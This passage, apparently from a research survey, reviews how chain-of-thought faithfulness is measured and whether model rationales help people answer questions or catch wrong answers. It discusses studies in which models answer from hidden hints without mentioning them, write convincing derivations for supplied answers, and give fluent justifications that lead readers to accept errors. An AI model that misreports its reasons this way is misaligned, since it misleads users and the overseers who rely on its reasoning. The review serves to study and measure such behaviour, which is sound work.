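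Suppose a metric gives equal scores on 90 of 100 pairs and scores the matching rationale higher on 7 of the other 10. Its diagnosticity is 0.07 because ties earn no credit, although it is right on 70% of the pairs it separates. If each tie counted as half a success, it would score 0.52. Without that half credit, a metric that labeled each rationale faithful or unfaithful at random with equal probability would score only 0.25, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for yes-or-no metrics.

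This also affects Zaman and Srivastava's comparison of yes-or-no and continuous scoring. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler test scored 0.008 when they recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when they measured how much its probability changed. They conclude that continuous metrics are more diagnostic. Most of the increase probably comes from breaking ties, but continuous metrics are still the better choice, because a metric that rarely separates two rationales is of little use for choosing between them.

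#### Whether the edits worked

The method also depends on the model using the edited facts. In the main experiments, the researchers put the new fact in the prompt and told the model to use it, rather than altering the model's weights. To check whether this worked, they tested whether the matching rationale was more predictable to the model than the mismatching one. It was for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, so the analogy results, including CC-SHAP's 0.94, are doubtful.

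Predictability is a fairly weak check of faithfulness. A model could predict the edited facts about Genghis Khan well and still answer from what it had memorized about him, and then neither rationale would be faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava also repeated three of the tasks with edits to Qwen's weights. The metrics' scores correlated at 0.90 or more with those from the prompt edits, which they take as a sign that the editing method matters little. But two metrics score near zero with both methods, and that alone produces a high correlation. The best fact-checking scores fell, from 0.82 to 0.46 for the filler test and from 0.75 to 0.48 for early answering.

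### Training on one metric and checking the others

Sun and colleagues avoid the need for known cases by testing whether the metrics agree. If two metrics measure the same property, training a model to score higher on one should also raise its score on the other. Their method, FaithMATE (2026), samples 40 chains of thought for each question, scores them with one metric, and trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. The researchers then test the model on the other metrics. They used questions from OpenBookQA and LogiQA and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

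The table covers the four tests that alter the written reasoning. Each figure is out of 36 combinations of model, dataset, training method and other metric.

| Metric | Another metric rose after training on this one | This metric rose after training on another |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 25 | 28 |
| Filler | 24 | 28 |
| Adding mistakes | 21 | 21 |
| Paraphrasing | 26 | 19 |

Overall, a metric rose in 96 of 144 cases (67%). About half would rise by chance if training had no systematic effect, so the metrics have only a little in common. Early answering and the filler test rose most often. Both remove text, so they may both be measuring the response to missing text rather than faithfulness.

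Training on the adding-mistakes test lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. A model does well on paraphrasing by keeping its answer, but does well on the other three tests by changing it. A model that only becomes more sensitive to any change will therefore do worse on paraphrasing and better on the rest. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues merged a Llama model trained on early answering with one trained on the filler test. The early answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38, but the paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal value of zero.

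Sun and colleagues also trained models on the unlearning test, which removes the content of a reasoning step from the model's weights. Training on one of the four text tests raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on unlearning raised scores on the text tests and CC-SHAP in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. They conclude that unlearning is the more reliable target, but the LogiQA count leaves out a Llama model trained by imitation, for which four of the five scores fell. With that model included, training on unlearning raised the other scores in 48 of 60 cases (80%), compared with 83% in the other direction, so there is little evidence that it transfers more reliably.

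These counts treat a rise of 0.0001 the same as a rise of 0.05, and most of the changes were small. The average gain across all metrics was 0.013 from imitation and 0.020 from learning preferences.

Even strong agreement among the metrics would not prove that they measure faithfulness, and Sun and colleagues say they are testing agreement rather than validity. In one of their examples, the model has to pick a good strategy to improve health, and the correct option is a spa trip. Before training, the model chose the spa but wrote that its benefits might not amount to better health. After training, it wrote that rest promotes health and a spa trip implies rest. The new reasoning supports the answer better, which could raise several scores at once, but it may not explain any more accurately why the model chose the spa.

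### Labels from expert readers

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts in language-model reasoning labeled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Since the experts could not see how a model had reached its answer, they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. The most common signs were skipped steps (24% of all signs) and selective explanation (20%).

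The experts' final kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the subject. This is very high, but they reached it after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't resolve. It shows that two people can learn to apply the same criteria, but not whether a model that skips steps is misreporting its reasons. Shen and colleagues leave that question to future work on the models' internals.

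They then tested eleven detection methods against the labels, scoring each by its F1 for finding unfaithful reasoning. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the logic questions, guessing scored 35, early answering 49 and adding mistakes 48. A language model that judged the whole chain scored 78. Model judges were generally the best detectors, but they had the advantage of reading the same text as the experts, so they could pick up the same signs. A test that perfectly measured what happened inside the model might still score badly if those signs misled the experts.

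*GRACE* (2026) has human labels for 2,044 reasoning steps, with a kappa of 0.82. The labels record whether each step is faithful to a source text, not to the model's own reasons.

### Detection on wrong answers

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reanalyzed 1,303 of the labeled chains by whether the answer was right. The experts had labeled as unfaithful 233 of the 514 chains with wrong answers (45%), but only 107 of the 789 with right answers (14%). Chains with wrong answers made up 69% of the unfaithful ones.

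A detector can therefore easily look useful just by recognizing wrong answers. The next table shows how well each signal separated unfaithful from faithful chains, measured by AUROC. This is the probability that a signal ranks a random unfaithful chain above a random faithful one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |
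| Effect of removing steps, reversed | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Shifts in the answer as steps are added, reversed | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Number of steps that earlier text doesn't support | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Language-model judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Knowing only that an answer was wrong did at least as well as any of the metrics. Among wrong answers, none of the metrics was detectably better than chance. The judge still worked on wrong answers, but noticeably less well than on right ones. This seriously limits how useful such metrics are for finding out why a system failed.

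The first two metrics also worked only when reversed. The step-removal test counts reasoning as more faithful if deleting steps changes the answer's probability more. Used this way, its AUROC was 0.35, so it tended to score unfaithful chains as more faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that solved the problem itself can work out the answer again after a deletion, while one that wrote an argument for a given answer may depend on every step. They note a similar result in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026), which reports that related metrics scored below chance on cases with constructed ground truth.

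The labels may partly explain this. The experts probably knew which answers were wrong, and may have been quicker to label bad reasoning unfaithful. The labels have also changed a lot. The number of unfaithful chains with right answers fell from 185 in Shen and colleagues' original count to 107 in the version analyzed here, even though the total number of chains grew from 1,183 to 1,303. In the original count, chains with wrong answers made up only 52% of the unfaithful ones.

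Angdembay and colleagues therefore built cases without human labels. They took problems that a model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. The step-removal test again scored below chance, at 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. As they partly acknowledge, this supports their result less than it seems to, because the comparison chains came from problems the models had solved unaided, where deleting steps should matter less. Llama also solved 59% of the hinted problems on another attempt without the hint, so in many cases it might have switched anyway.

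They also tested whether constructed cases resemble the ones people label unfaithful. They produced unfaithful chains in seven models by giving each model the correct answer and asking for a convincing derivation. Simple classifiers using the model's internal activity distinguished these chains from genuine solutions in all seven. But when tested against human labels in two of the models, the classifiers did not identify the chains that experts had called unfaithful significantly better than chance overall. Classifiers trained on the hinted math problems did somewhat better for Llama's wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.62, but not for Qwen's. Cases that are easy to construct may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary unfaithfulness. The same concern applies to the rationales that Zaman and Srivastava wrote for their edited models.

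### One property or several

The metrics may disagree because they all measure faithfulness with a lot of error, or because they measure different properties under the same name.

Some of the disagreements are too one-sided to be random error. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared the two ways of judging disclosure in the planted-hint experiment. For hints attributed to a professor, the keyword-based method accepted 883 rationales that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only 2 that the keyword-based method rejected. Young attributes the gap to Claude's stricter standard. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the 12 models, with Qwen 3.5 27B first by one method and seventh by the other.

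The conflict between adding mistakes and paraphrasing is also systematic. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scored the effect of each alteration in three ways, and every pair of scores correlated at 0.67 or higher. This suggests that large disagreements between metrics come mostly from what researchers alter and less from how they calculate the score.

Measures of a model's internal activity also disagree with each other. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* measured how much the internal features behind a direct answer overlap with those active after the model has reasoned, and how much the answer depends on the shared features. When the overlap was above its median, the dependence was above its median 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Evidently, a model can use the same features in both cases without its answer depending on them.

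A metric can fail at its own stated purpose, which is the argument for blaming bad measurement. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into narrower properties, including whether the written reasoning is necessary for the answer, and measures necessity in two ways. The paper used an outside criterion to predict how two models would rank. One measure gave the predicted order and the other reversed it. Both were supposed to measure the same property, so the disagreement can't be explained by saying that faithfulness is several properties. That explanation can also become an excuse for any metric that fails a check, since the metric might be measuring something else.

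Both explanations are probably right. The metrics target several different properties, and most measure theirs poorly. This makes it hard to justify averaging them into a single faithfulness score, and a fair test of a metric needs cases designed for the property it targets. For example, if researchers show the Berlin copy of the model the London rationale, the model may rely on that text. Early answering could then correctly detect this, but causal diagnosticity would count it as a mistake.

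A better test of whether a model uses its written reasoning would put an invented fact only in that reasoning, so the model could not get it elsewhere. Editing the model's weights, as Zaman and Srivastava did, would suit metrics that measure whether a rationale matches the model's stored knowledge. The unlearning test is the obvious metric to check by editing weights, but it was not among the seven they compared.

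## Whether rationales help people answer questions

Even an unfaithful rationale can help somebody answer a question, so researchers can test human utility without first deciding which faithfulness metric to trust. If people answer both before and after reading the rationale, their gain in accuracy is

$$\text{human utility} = P(\text{wrong before, right after}) - P(\text{right before, wrong after}).$$

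### When a rationale can help

A rationale can raise accuracy only if it gives readers something they lacked, such as a fact, a step of reasoning or the answer. Almost everyone already knows that people eat hamburgers with friends to have fun, so even an excellent rationale for that answer can't help much. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues avoided commonsense questions, which people answered better than models did at the time, and used StrategyQA and OpenBookQA.

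One StrategyQA question is whether the economist Alan Greenspan has lived through at least a baker's dozen (13) of presidents. Few people can count them from memory. A model's rationale gave his birth year, 1926, and listed 14 presidents from Roosevelt to Trump. It left out Coolidge and Hoover, but 14 is enough to make the answer yes. With the rationale, the readers' majority answer changed from no to yes.

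New information also has to fit what the reader knows. *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) counts an explanation as informative only if it introduces a concept the reader didn't know and connects it to something they did. Suppose someone with high-school physics asks why the sky is blue. An explanation that mentions the "solar zenith angle" without defining it doesn't connect to what they know, and one that only mentions sunlight hitting bits of air adds nothing new. Participants with graduate degrees in physics found GPT-4's explanations for graduates informative on only 19% of questions. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether the explanations would have helped anyone answer more accurately.

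Giving readers information they lack can also fail to help them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people questions about a long passage they hadn't read in full, and gave them one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help. Adding counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), didn't help either. The arguments presumably contained useful facts, but readers who can't check the passage have little basis for choosing between them.

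### Answering, reading and answering again

Joshi and colleagues had five crowd workers answer each question, read a model's rationale and answer again. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two smaller models, T5-3B and T5-Large, all far weaker than current models. The researchers took the majority answer at each stage and sorted the rationales into three categories:

- Useful: the majority was wrong before reading and right afterwards.
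- Not useful: the majority was wrong afterwards, whatever it had answered before.
- Unsure: the majority was right both times.

The last column of the table adds the useful and unsure shares, which gives the share of questions that readers got right after reading.

| Questions | Source of rationales | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | All three models | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% | 65.0% |
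| | GPT-3 | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% | 74.2% |
| | T5-3B | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% | 64.8% |
| | T5-Large | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% | 55.9% |
| OpenBookQA | All three models | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% | 45.1% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the rationales' usefulness to people is far from satisfactory. The rationales may well have been poor, but the categories make it hard to tell.

The "not useful" category includes both rationales that failed to help and rationales that did harm. For example, one question is whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with his longtime rival Jeffrey Atkins (Ja Rule). The rationale stated that the two had recorded together and that Atkins had a reputation as a good friend. It could have led readers to abandon the right answer or left them as wrong as before, and it would be "not useful" in either case, although the paper describes these rationales as misleading.

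"Unsure" has the opposite problem. It includes questions that nobody needed help with, such as whether a sea turtle can play tennis with a racket. It also includes questions that readers guessed correctly before the rationale gave them a good reason. For example, a reader may have guessed that gorillas don't fight panda bears without thinking about where either animal lives. Learning that gorillas are native to Africa and pandas to China would help that reader without changing their answer.

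The published shares therefore aren't enough to calculate the gain in accuracy. On StrategyQA, rationales changed the majority answer from wrong to right on 17.8% of questions, but they may have changed it from right to wrong on anywhere from none to 35.0%. Human utility could therefore be anywhere from −17.2 to +17.8 points. For OpenBookQA, the range is −39.6 to +15.3.

The share of useful rationales is also hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on how many readers were wrong at first. If readers guessed at random both times on yes/no questions, 25% of rationales would count as useful, which is more than any of these models achieved. A control group that answered twice without a rationale would have shown how often people change their answers anyway.

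Comparisons between the models are more informative, because the questions were the same and readers should have started from about the same accuracy. Readers' accuracy was 18 percentage points higher after reading GPT-3's rationales than after reading T5-Large's, although T5-Large itself answered 67.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 60.0%.

### Predicting which rationales will help

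Joshi and colleagues also tested whether a rationale is more likely to be useful when the model's own answer is right. They used Theil's U, the share of the uncertainty about one variable that disappears when the other is known. It was only 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OpenBookQA. Similarity to human rationales, measured by BERTScore, was also only weakly related to usefulness, with correlation ratios of 0.041 and 0.055.

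The low figures for accuracy make the relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and readers answer correctly on 70% of the questions it got right but only 50% of those it got wrong. That 20-point difference would matter a great deal to readers, but Theil's U between the model being right and the readers being right would be just 0.03. The reported figures show that the model's accuracy is a poor predictor of a rationale's category, but a wrong answer could still do substantial harm.

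The researchers then had people judge eight properties of each rationale, such as whether it was grammatical, factually valid, concise or new to the reader. No single property predicted correct answers well. Among pairs of properties, being grammatical and giving away the answer raised the odds of a correct response the most.

A rationale with six of the eight properties had log odds of 0.139, or a probability of about 53%, that the reader would answer correctly. The other two properties, coherence (freedom from irrelevant additions) and association with the model's own answer, were not required. It makes sense that association was not required, since clear support for a wrong answer will mislead people. However, the judges often disagreed about the properties, with an average agreement of 0.17 to 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so these results are fairly weak evidence.

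### Related questions and GEN-U

If a rationale teaches something, it should also help with other questions that depend on the same knowledge. Joshi and colleagues had GPT-3 write three kinds of related question, and people checked them:

- A rephrasing asks nearly the same thing. "Was Iggy Pop named after his father?" became a question about whether his name was derived from his father's.
- A counterfactual uses the same facts but reverses the answer. "Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disney Land?" (yes) became "Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land?" (no).
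- A similar-reasoning question reuses part of the argument. "Can vitamin C rich fruits be bad for health?" became "Can oranges be bad for health?"

People answered each related question before and after reading the rationale for the original one. Useful rationales generally raised their accuracy, and human-written rationales helped most. Rationales in the "not useful" category often lowered accuracy, which is direct evidence that at least some of them mislead people. "Unsure" rationales did about as well as useful ones on rephrased and counterfactual questions but worse on questions that required similar reasoning.

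Correct answers to the rephrased questions are weak evidence of learning, because a reader who has learned only the original answer can repeat it. The counterfactual questions are a better test because repeating that answer would be wrong.

Testing people on thousands of related questions is expensive, so Joshi and colleagues built an automatic version, GEN-U, in which small language models replace the readers. For each related question, one model answers without the rationale and another with it:

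$$s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{wrong without it, right with it} \\ 0 & \text{right both times} \\ -1 & \text{wrong with it.} \end{cases}$$

GEN-U is the most common value of $s_i$ across the related questions. If four related questions score 1, 1, 0 and −1, GEN-U is 1. GEN-U has the same flaw as the human categories, because −1 covers both a rationale that caused an error and one that failed to fix it. The association between GEN-U and human utility, measured by Theil's U, was 0.227. This is much higher than the 0.035 for model accuracy, though Joshi and colleagues still call it low.

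They then trained T5-Large with GEN-U as the reward. On the 458 test questions, useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0% (about nine more), "not useful" ones fell from 44.1% to 40.2% (about 18 fewer), and the model's own accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1% (about nine fewer correct answers). Changes this small could easily be noise. GPT-3's rationales were still considerably better for readers, so training on the score made up only a small part of the difference between the two models.

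Other evidence suggests that people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to what they learn from it. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025), participants trained on electrical circuits and then took tests in two related domains. Explanations from language models gave them no advantage over learning by themselves, although raters judged them to be of higher quality. Concise expert explanations did improve initial performance.

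### Quiz players with a computer teammate

Readers in these studies get only a rationale, but in practice people often also see a system's answer and decide how much to rely on it. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, studied this with Quizbowl, a trivia game that reveals each question word by word, with the hardest clues first. A player can interrupt at any point, winning ten points for a correct answer and losing five for a wrong one.

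The computer teammate searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for text that matched the clues. The researchers randomly switched three aids on and off for players: a list of the computer's guesses with scores, passages of evidence for its top guess, and highlights on the words in the question that matched the evidence. Feng and Boyd-Graber analyzed 1,983 answers from 30 quiz enthusiasts and 600 from 30 novices. They used a regression to separate the effect of each aid from player skill and question difficulty.

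Highlights helped the experts most, and evidence helped the novices most. This fits the idea that a gain depends on what the reader lacks, since an expert who half remembers the answer may need only a pointer to the right clue, while a novice needs the facts. Experts also gained more from getting both together. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts can take in more information in the time available and know when to look away from the question.

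One question described an essay whose author refused to pay a poll tax that supported the Mexican-American War. The evidence mentioned Thoreau and his night in jail, and three experts who saw it correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before half the question had appeared. Without the evidence, no expert answered correctly until 72% of the question had appeared. But on a question about Copernicus, three experts rejected the computer's correct guess, possibly because of the "not" in the evidence, which included a statement that a preface to his book "was not actually by him".

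Novices normally waited much longer than experts before answering. With the aids, they answered about as early as the experts did, despite being less accurate and worse at ignoring bad suggestions. They got more questions right early, but they trusted the computer too much for their level of skill.

The study can't fully separate the benefit of seeing a reason from the benefit of seeing an answer. The evidence panel in the published interface shows the computer's top guess, so a novice could benefit just by copying it. The experts also competed against each other while the novices played alone, which may account for some of the difference between the groups.

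### Law-school questions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer more cleanly. It used 20 logical reasoning questions like those in the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The system got 65% of them right, and people working alone in a pilot got 67%, so people could not do well by always accepting the system's answers or by always ignoring them. About 100 people answered under each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the system's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation of at most two sentences.

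Seeing the system's answer and confidence made people 20.1% more accurate, in relative terms, than working alone. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy further (p = 0.64). Nor did explaining the two most likely answers, whether always or only when the system was unsure. Compared with showing only the confidence, explaining the top answer made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

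The explanations in this study could hardly have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, right or wrong, in the same tone and at the same length. Few people seem to have tried to judge the advice by its explanation anyway, since only 2% of the LSAT comments that the researchers analyzed mentioned using an explanation to check the system's reasoning.

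The net effect of a persuasive explanation depends on how often the system is right. If it is right with probability $p$, and the explanation adds $g$ points of accuracy when it is right and costs $l$ points when it is wrong, then

$$\text{net gain} = p\,g - (1-p)\,l.$$

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found the same pattern in 257 medical students making diagnoses. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and made their decisions worse when it was wrong. A loss of 17 points on the wrong cases would cancel that gain overall. If the AI were right 95% of the time, even the largest possible loss would not cancel the same gain.

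Bansal and colleagues point out that the systems in earlier studies were more accurate than the people using them, which helps explain why those studies favored explanations. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the system 87.0%, and people using the system 74.6%. Anything that made people defer to the system more would have raised their accuracy, and copying its every answer would have raised it to 87.0%.

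More recent models write their own explanations, and the results on LSAT questions conflict. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten such questions and a chatbot. People who saw only the chatbot's answers averaged 6.18 correct, and those who also saw summaries of its reasoning averaged 6.11. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.3 questions, so the summaries could have raised accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. They did increase people's trust in the system. In every group, people believed they had solved about eight of the ten.

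A third group, which saw the full reasoning, got only 5.46 right. This is weaker evidence against long rationales than it seems, because the full reasoning came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5, and people had to press a button to see the model's answer. The two models had the same score on these questions, but their reasoning may have differed in quality, and some people may never have looked at the answer.

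Cohen, Feng and Bloch reported a more favorable LSAT result in 2026. According to the original abstract, people were most accurate with explanations from a language model, ahead of expert-written explanations and displayed probabilities, and these explanations also best helped them recover from the system's errors. On visual puzzles, explanations did not improve accuracy beyond showing the system's answer alone, and they made it harder for people to recover from its errors. The first version described a general "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations raise confidence without reliably raising accuracy. A revision in August 2026 reportedly withdrew that general claim and may have changed other details, so these results are provisional.

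If the difference between the tasks holds up, it may be because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. A reader can compare each sentence of the explanation with the text, but has to translate a verbal description of a visual pattern back into shapes before checking it.

### What a fair comparison keeps fixed

The most important design choice in these studies is whether people see the model's answer. If people get 60% of questions right alone, 70% with the model's answer, and 71% with the answer and its rationale, the answer has added 10 points and the rationale 1. Comparing only the first and last groups would attribute all 11 points to the rationale. A rationale can also reveal an answer that the study hides, so studies that hide the answer still need a group that sees the answer alone.

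The choice of baseline can also determine whether people seem to have done well. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an LSAT study in which help from a language model raised people's accuracy by 10%. When the researchers made the model equally likely to be right or wrong, people using it did 4% worse than the model alone. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, the model was also right half the time, but all three groups beat its score. All three groups had the chatbot, however, so the study can't show whether the chatbot helped.

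Time is harder to equalize, because reading a rationale takes time that people could spend on the question. Participants in that study took an average of 43 minutes with answers only and 59 minutes with summaries, though they spent some of the extra time rating the reasoning. If a rationale helps only because it makes people spend longer on a question, asking them to think again might work as well. In Quizbowl, speed is part of the score, so an aid can be useful even if it only helps people reach the same answer sooner.

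When people see the system's advice also matters. Bansal and colleagues showed it from the start and suspect that this anchored people to it. Having people answer first, as Joshi and colleagues did, reduces this problem and shows how well each person does unaided. Researchers can then report results separately for people whose first answers were right and people whose first answers were wrong. If novices learn a lot from a rationale that distracts experts, the gain and the loss could cancel out in an overall average.

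## Whether rationales help people tell right answers from wrong ones

People who use a question-answering system usually have to decide whether to accept its answer. Their overall accuracy in these decisions can hide how well a rationale helps them catch wrong answers.

Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A reader who accepts every answer judges 90% of them correctly but catches no errors. A reader who accepts 80 of the 90 right answers and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones judges only 88% correctly. Balanced accuracy corrects for the imbalance between right and wrong answers by averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The first reader scores (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, and the second scores (88.9% + 80%)/2, or about 84%.

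### Measuring error verifiability

Some answers are easy to judge without any rationale. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, therefore measure error verifiability with two judgments of each answer, one from the question and answer alone and one with the model's justification as well. Let $G$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $c_0$ be 1 if the judgment without the justification is correct, and $c_j$ be 1 if the judgment with it is correct. Then

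$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}}\ \sum_{k \in \{0,1\}} P(c_j = 1 \mid G = g,\ c_0 = k).$$

Each of the four terms corresponds to one cell, and every cell has equal weight regardless of how many answers it contains. The table uses an example of 100 answers. Its last two columns show how many answers each of two readers judges correctly with the justifications.

| Answer | Judgment without the justification | Answers in the cell | Reader who accepts everything | Reader who uses the justifications |
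|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| Right | Reject | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Reject | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong | Accept | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The first reader scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and the second scores (0.975 + 0.6 + 1 + 0.6)/4, or about 0.79. Their ordinary accuracy is much closer, at 90% and 92%. Both readers were right on 85 answers without the justifications, so measured by ordinary accuracy, the first reader would appear to gain five points from the justifications despite having stopped catching errors.

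The score doesn't measure how much a justification adds. A reader who is right 80% of the time with or without justifications, but makes mistakes on different answers each time, would score 0.8 even if the justifications didn't help. Comparing the scores of different justifications is therefore safer than interpreting a single score. The scores for very accurate models are also noisy, because a few wrong answers account for half of the score.

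Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge a model's answers to 40 competition math problems. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight others with them. Their judgments were 83.6% correct without justifications and 80.9% correct with them. The justifications gave no detectable help, but the difference, about four judgments out of roughly 150, is too small to establish that they did harm. The students had passed a placement test and could often check the answers themselves, so the justifications could add little.

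Three small language models judged the same answers. When they judged without reasoning first, justifications raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. The researchers take this as a sign that justifications help weaker readers more. However, they had chosen half of the answers because models misjudged them when not reasoning first, so the low starting accuracy was largely a result of how the answers were selected.

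### Accurate models and hidden errors

Zhu and colleagues used these three models as readers for the rest of their experiments. The models agreed moderately with the students, with a kappa of about 0.5 in the setups that matched the students best.

Seven models answered questions from five benchmarks on math and factual knowledge. On every benchmark, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest verifiability scores, mainly because readers missed more of their errors. As two small models were trained, their accuracy on grade-school math rose by up to 56 points, while their verifiability barely changed overall. For one model, training on human preferences reduced how often readers caught the errors they had missed at first, from 72% to 60%.

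The researchers suggest that preference training makes wrong answers more fluent, which removes signs of error. That is plausible, but the models also got different questions wrong. A stronger model's remaining errors are probably on harder questions, where a small model would struggle to spot a mistake however the justification was written. The finding still matters to users because they have to judge whatever errors remain.

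Rewriting a justification in a clearer style didn't reliably help. Simplified versions lowered the score on grade-school math by up to 0.08. Making the least confident justifications sound uncertain didn't help much either, because the models often didn't know when they were wrong. Two other methods did better, and both add information that the original justification lacks:

- Reflect-and-rephrase compares a response with other responses to the same question, then rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. It raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 on math but had no consistent effect on factual questions.
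- Oracle-rephrase has a stronger model check each factual claim in the justification and flag doubtful ones in the text. It raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions.

Neither method changes the answer. The second helps the reader mostly by providing a stronger model's opinion, and a system with access to that model might do better to use it to correct the answer.

### The argument for checkable explanations

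Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. Their main example is a maze. Given only a system's answer that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path.

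Checking a drawn path can show that a route exists, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other route. The check's usefulness also depends on the question. A path to one exit hardly helps a person decide which of three exits is nearest, because they still have to find the paths to the other two.

Whether a reader can check an answer from a highlighted rationale depends on the question. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from one sentence in a trusted encyclopedia saying that he was born in Ulm, but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

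Fok and Weld want the person and the system together to do better than either would alone. If the system is right with probability $p$, the person is right with probability $h$ when working alone, and the explanation makes checking perfect, then the person can accept every right answer and work out the rest:

$$\text{joint accuracy} = p + (1-p)\,h.$$

If a person could reliably check a system's answers, even a system that is right only 10% of the time could raise the person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. Without checking, the person can at best follow either their own judgment or the system, whichever is usually more accurate.

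Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In five of them, including the Quizbowl study by Feng and Boyd-Graber, they judged that the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five, people and systems together did better than either alone. Explanations did not clearly produce this benefit in any of the other 24. This split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were public.

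On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision, since a person can check a drawn path regardless of how the system found it. Fok and Weld also object to calling every accepted error over-reliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, accepting the system's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right. Their point about blame is fair, but researchers still need to count accepted errors to find out whether an explanation helps people notice them.

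### Explanations compared with source passages

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the five favorable tests. A system used Wikipedia to answer real Google queries, and crowd workers accepted or rejected its answers. Each of the seven groups had 75 workers, and each worker judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. A worker earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

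Some workers heard the answers, as they would from a voice assistant, and others read them on a screen. In speech, explaining an answer with a sentence from Wikipedia, a longer passage or a human-written summary worked better than stating the system's confidence. The single sentence worked best in speech and the longer passage worked best on a screen, probably because listeners can't skim or go back. However, the sentences and summaries also often misled listeners into accepting wrong answers.

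The results are somewhat biased in favor of explanations because González and colleagues removed questions where the answer was right but the explanation didn't support it. In ordinary use, such an explanation could lead people to reject a right answer.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared justifications written by a language model with passages quoted from a source. It used claims that people had written to fool others. One was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Eighty crowd workers, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether 20 such claims were true. ChatGPT's explanations supported the correct verdict for 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got right and on those it got wrong, with the average of the two in the last column.

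| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 66.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 61% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% | 65% |

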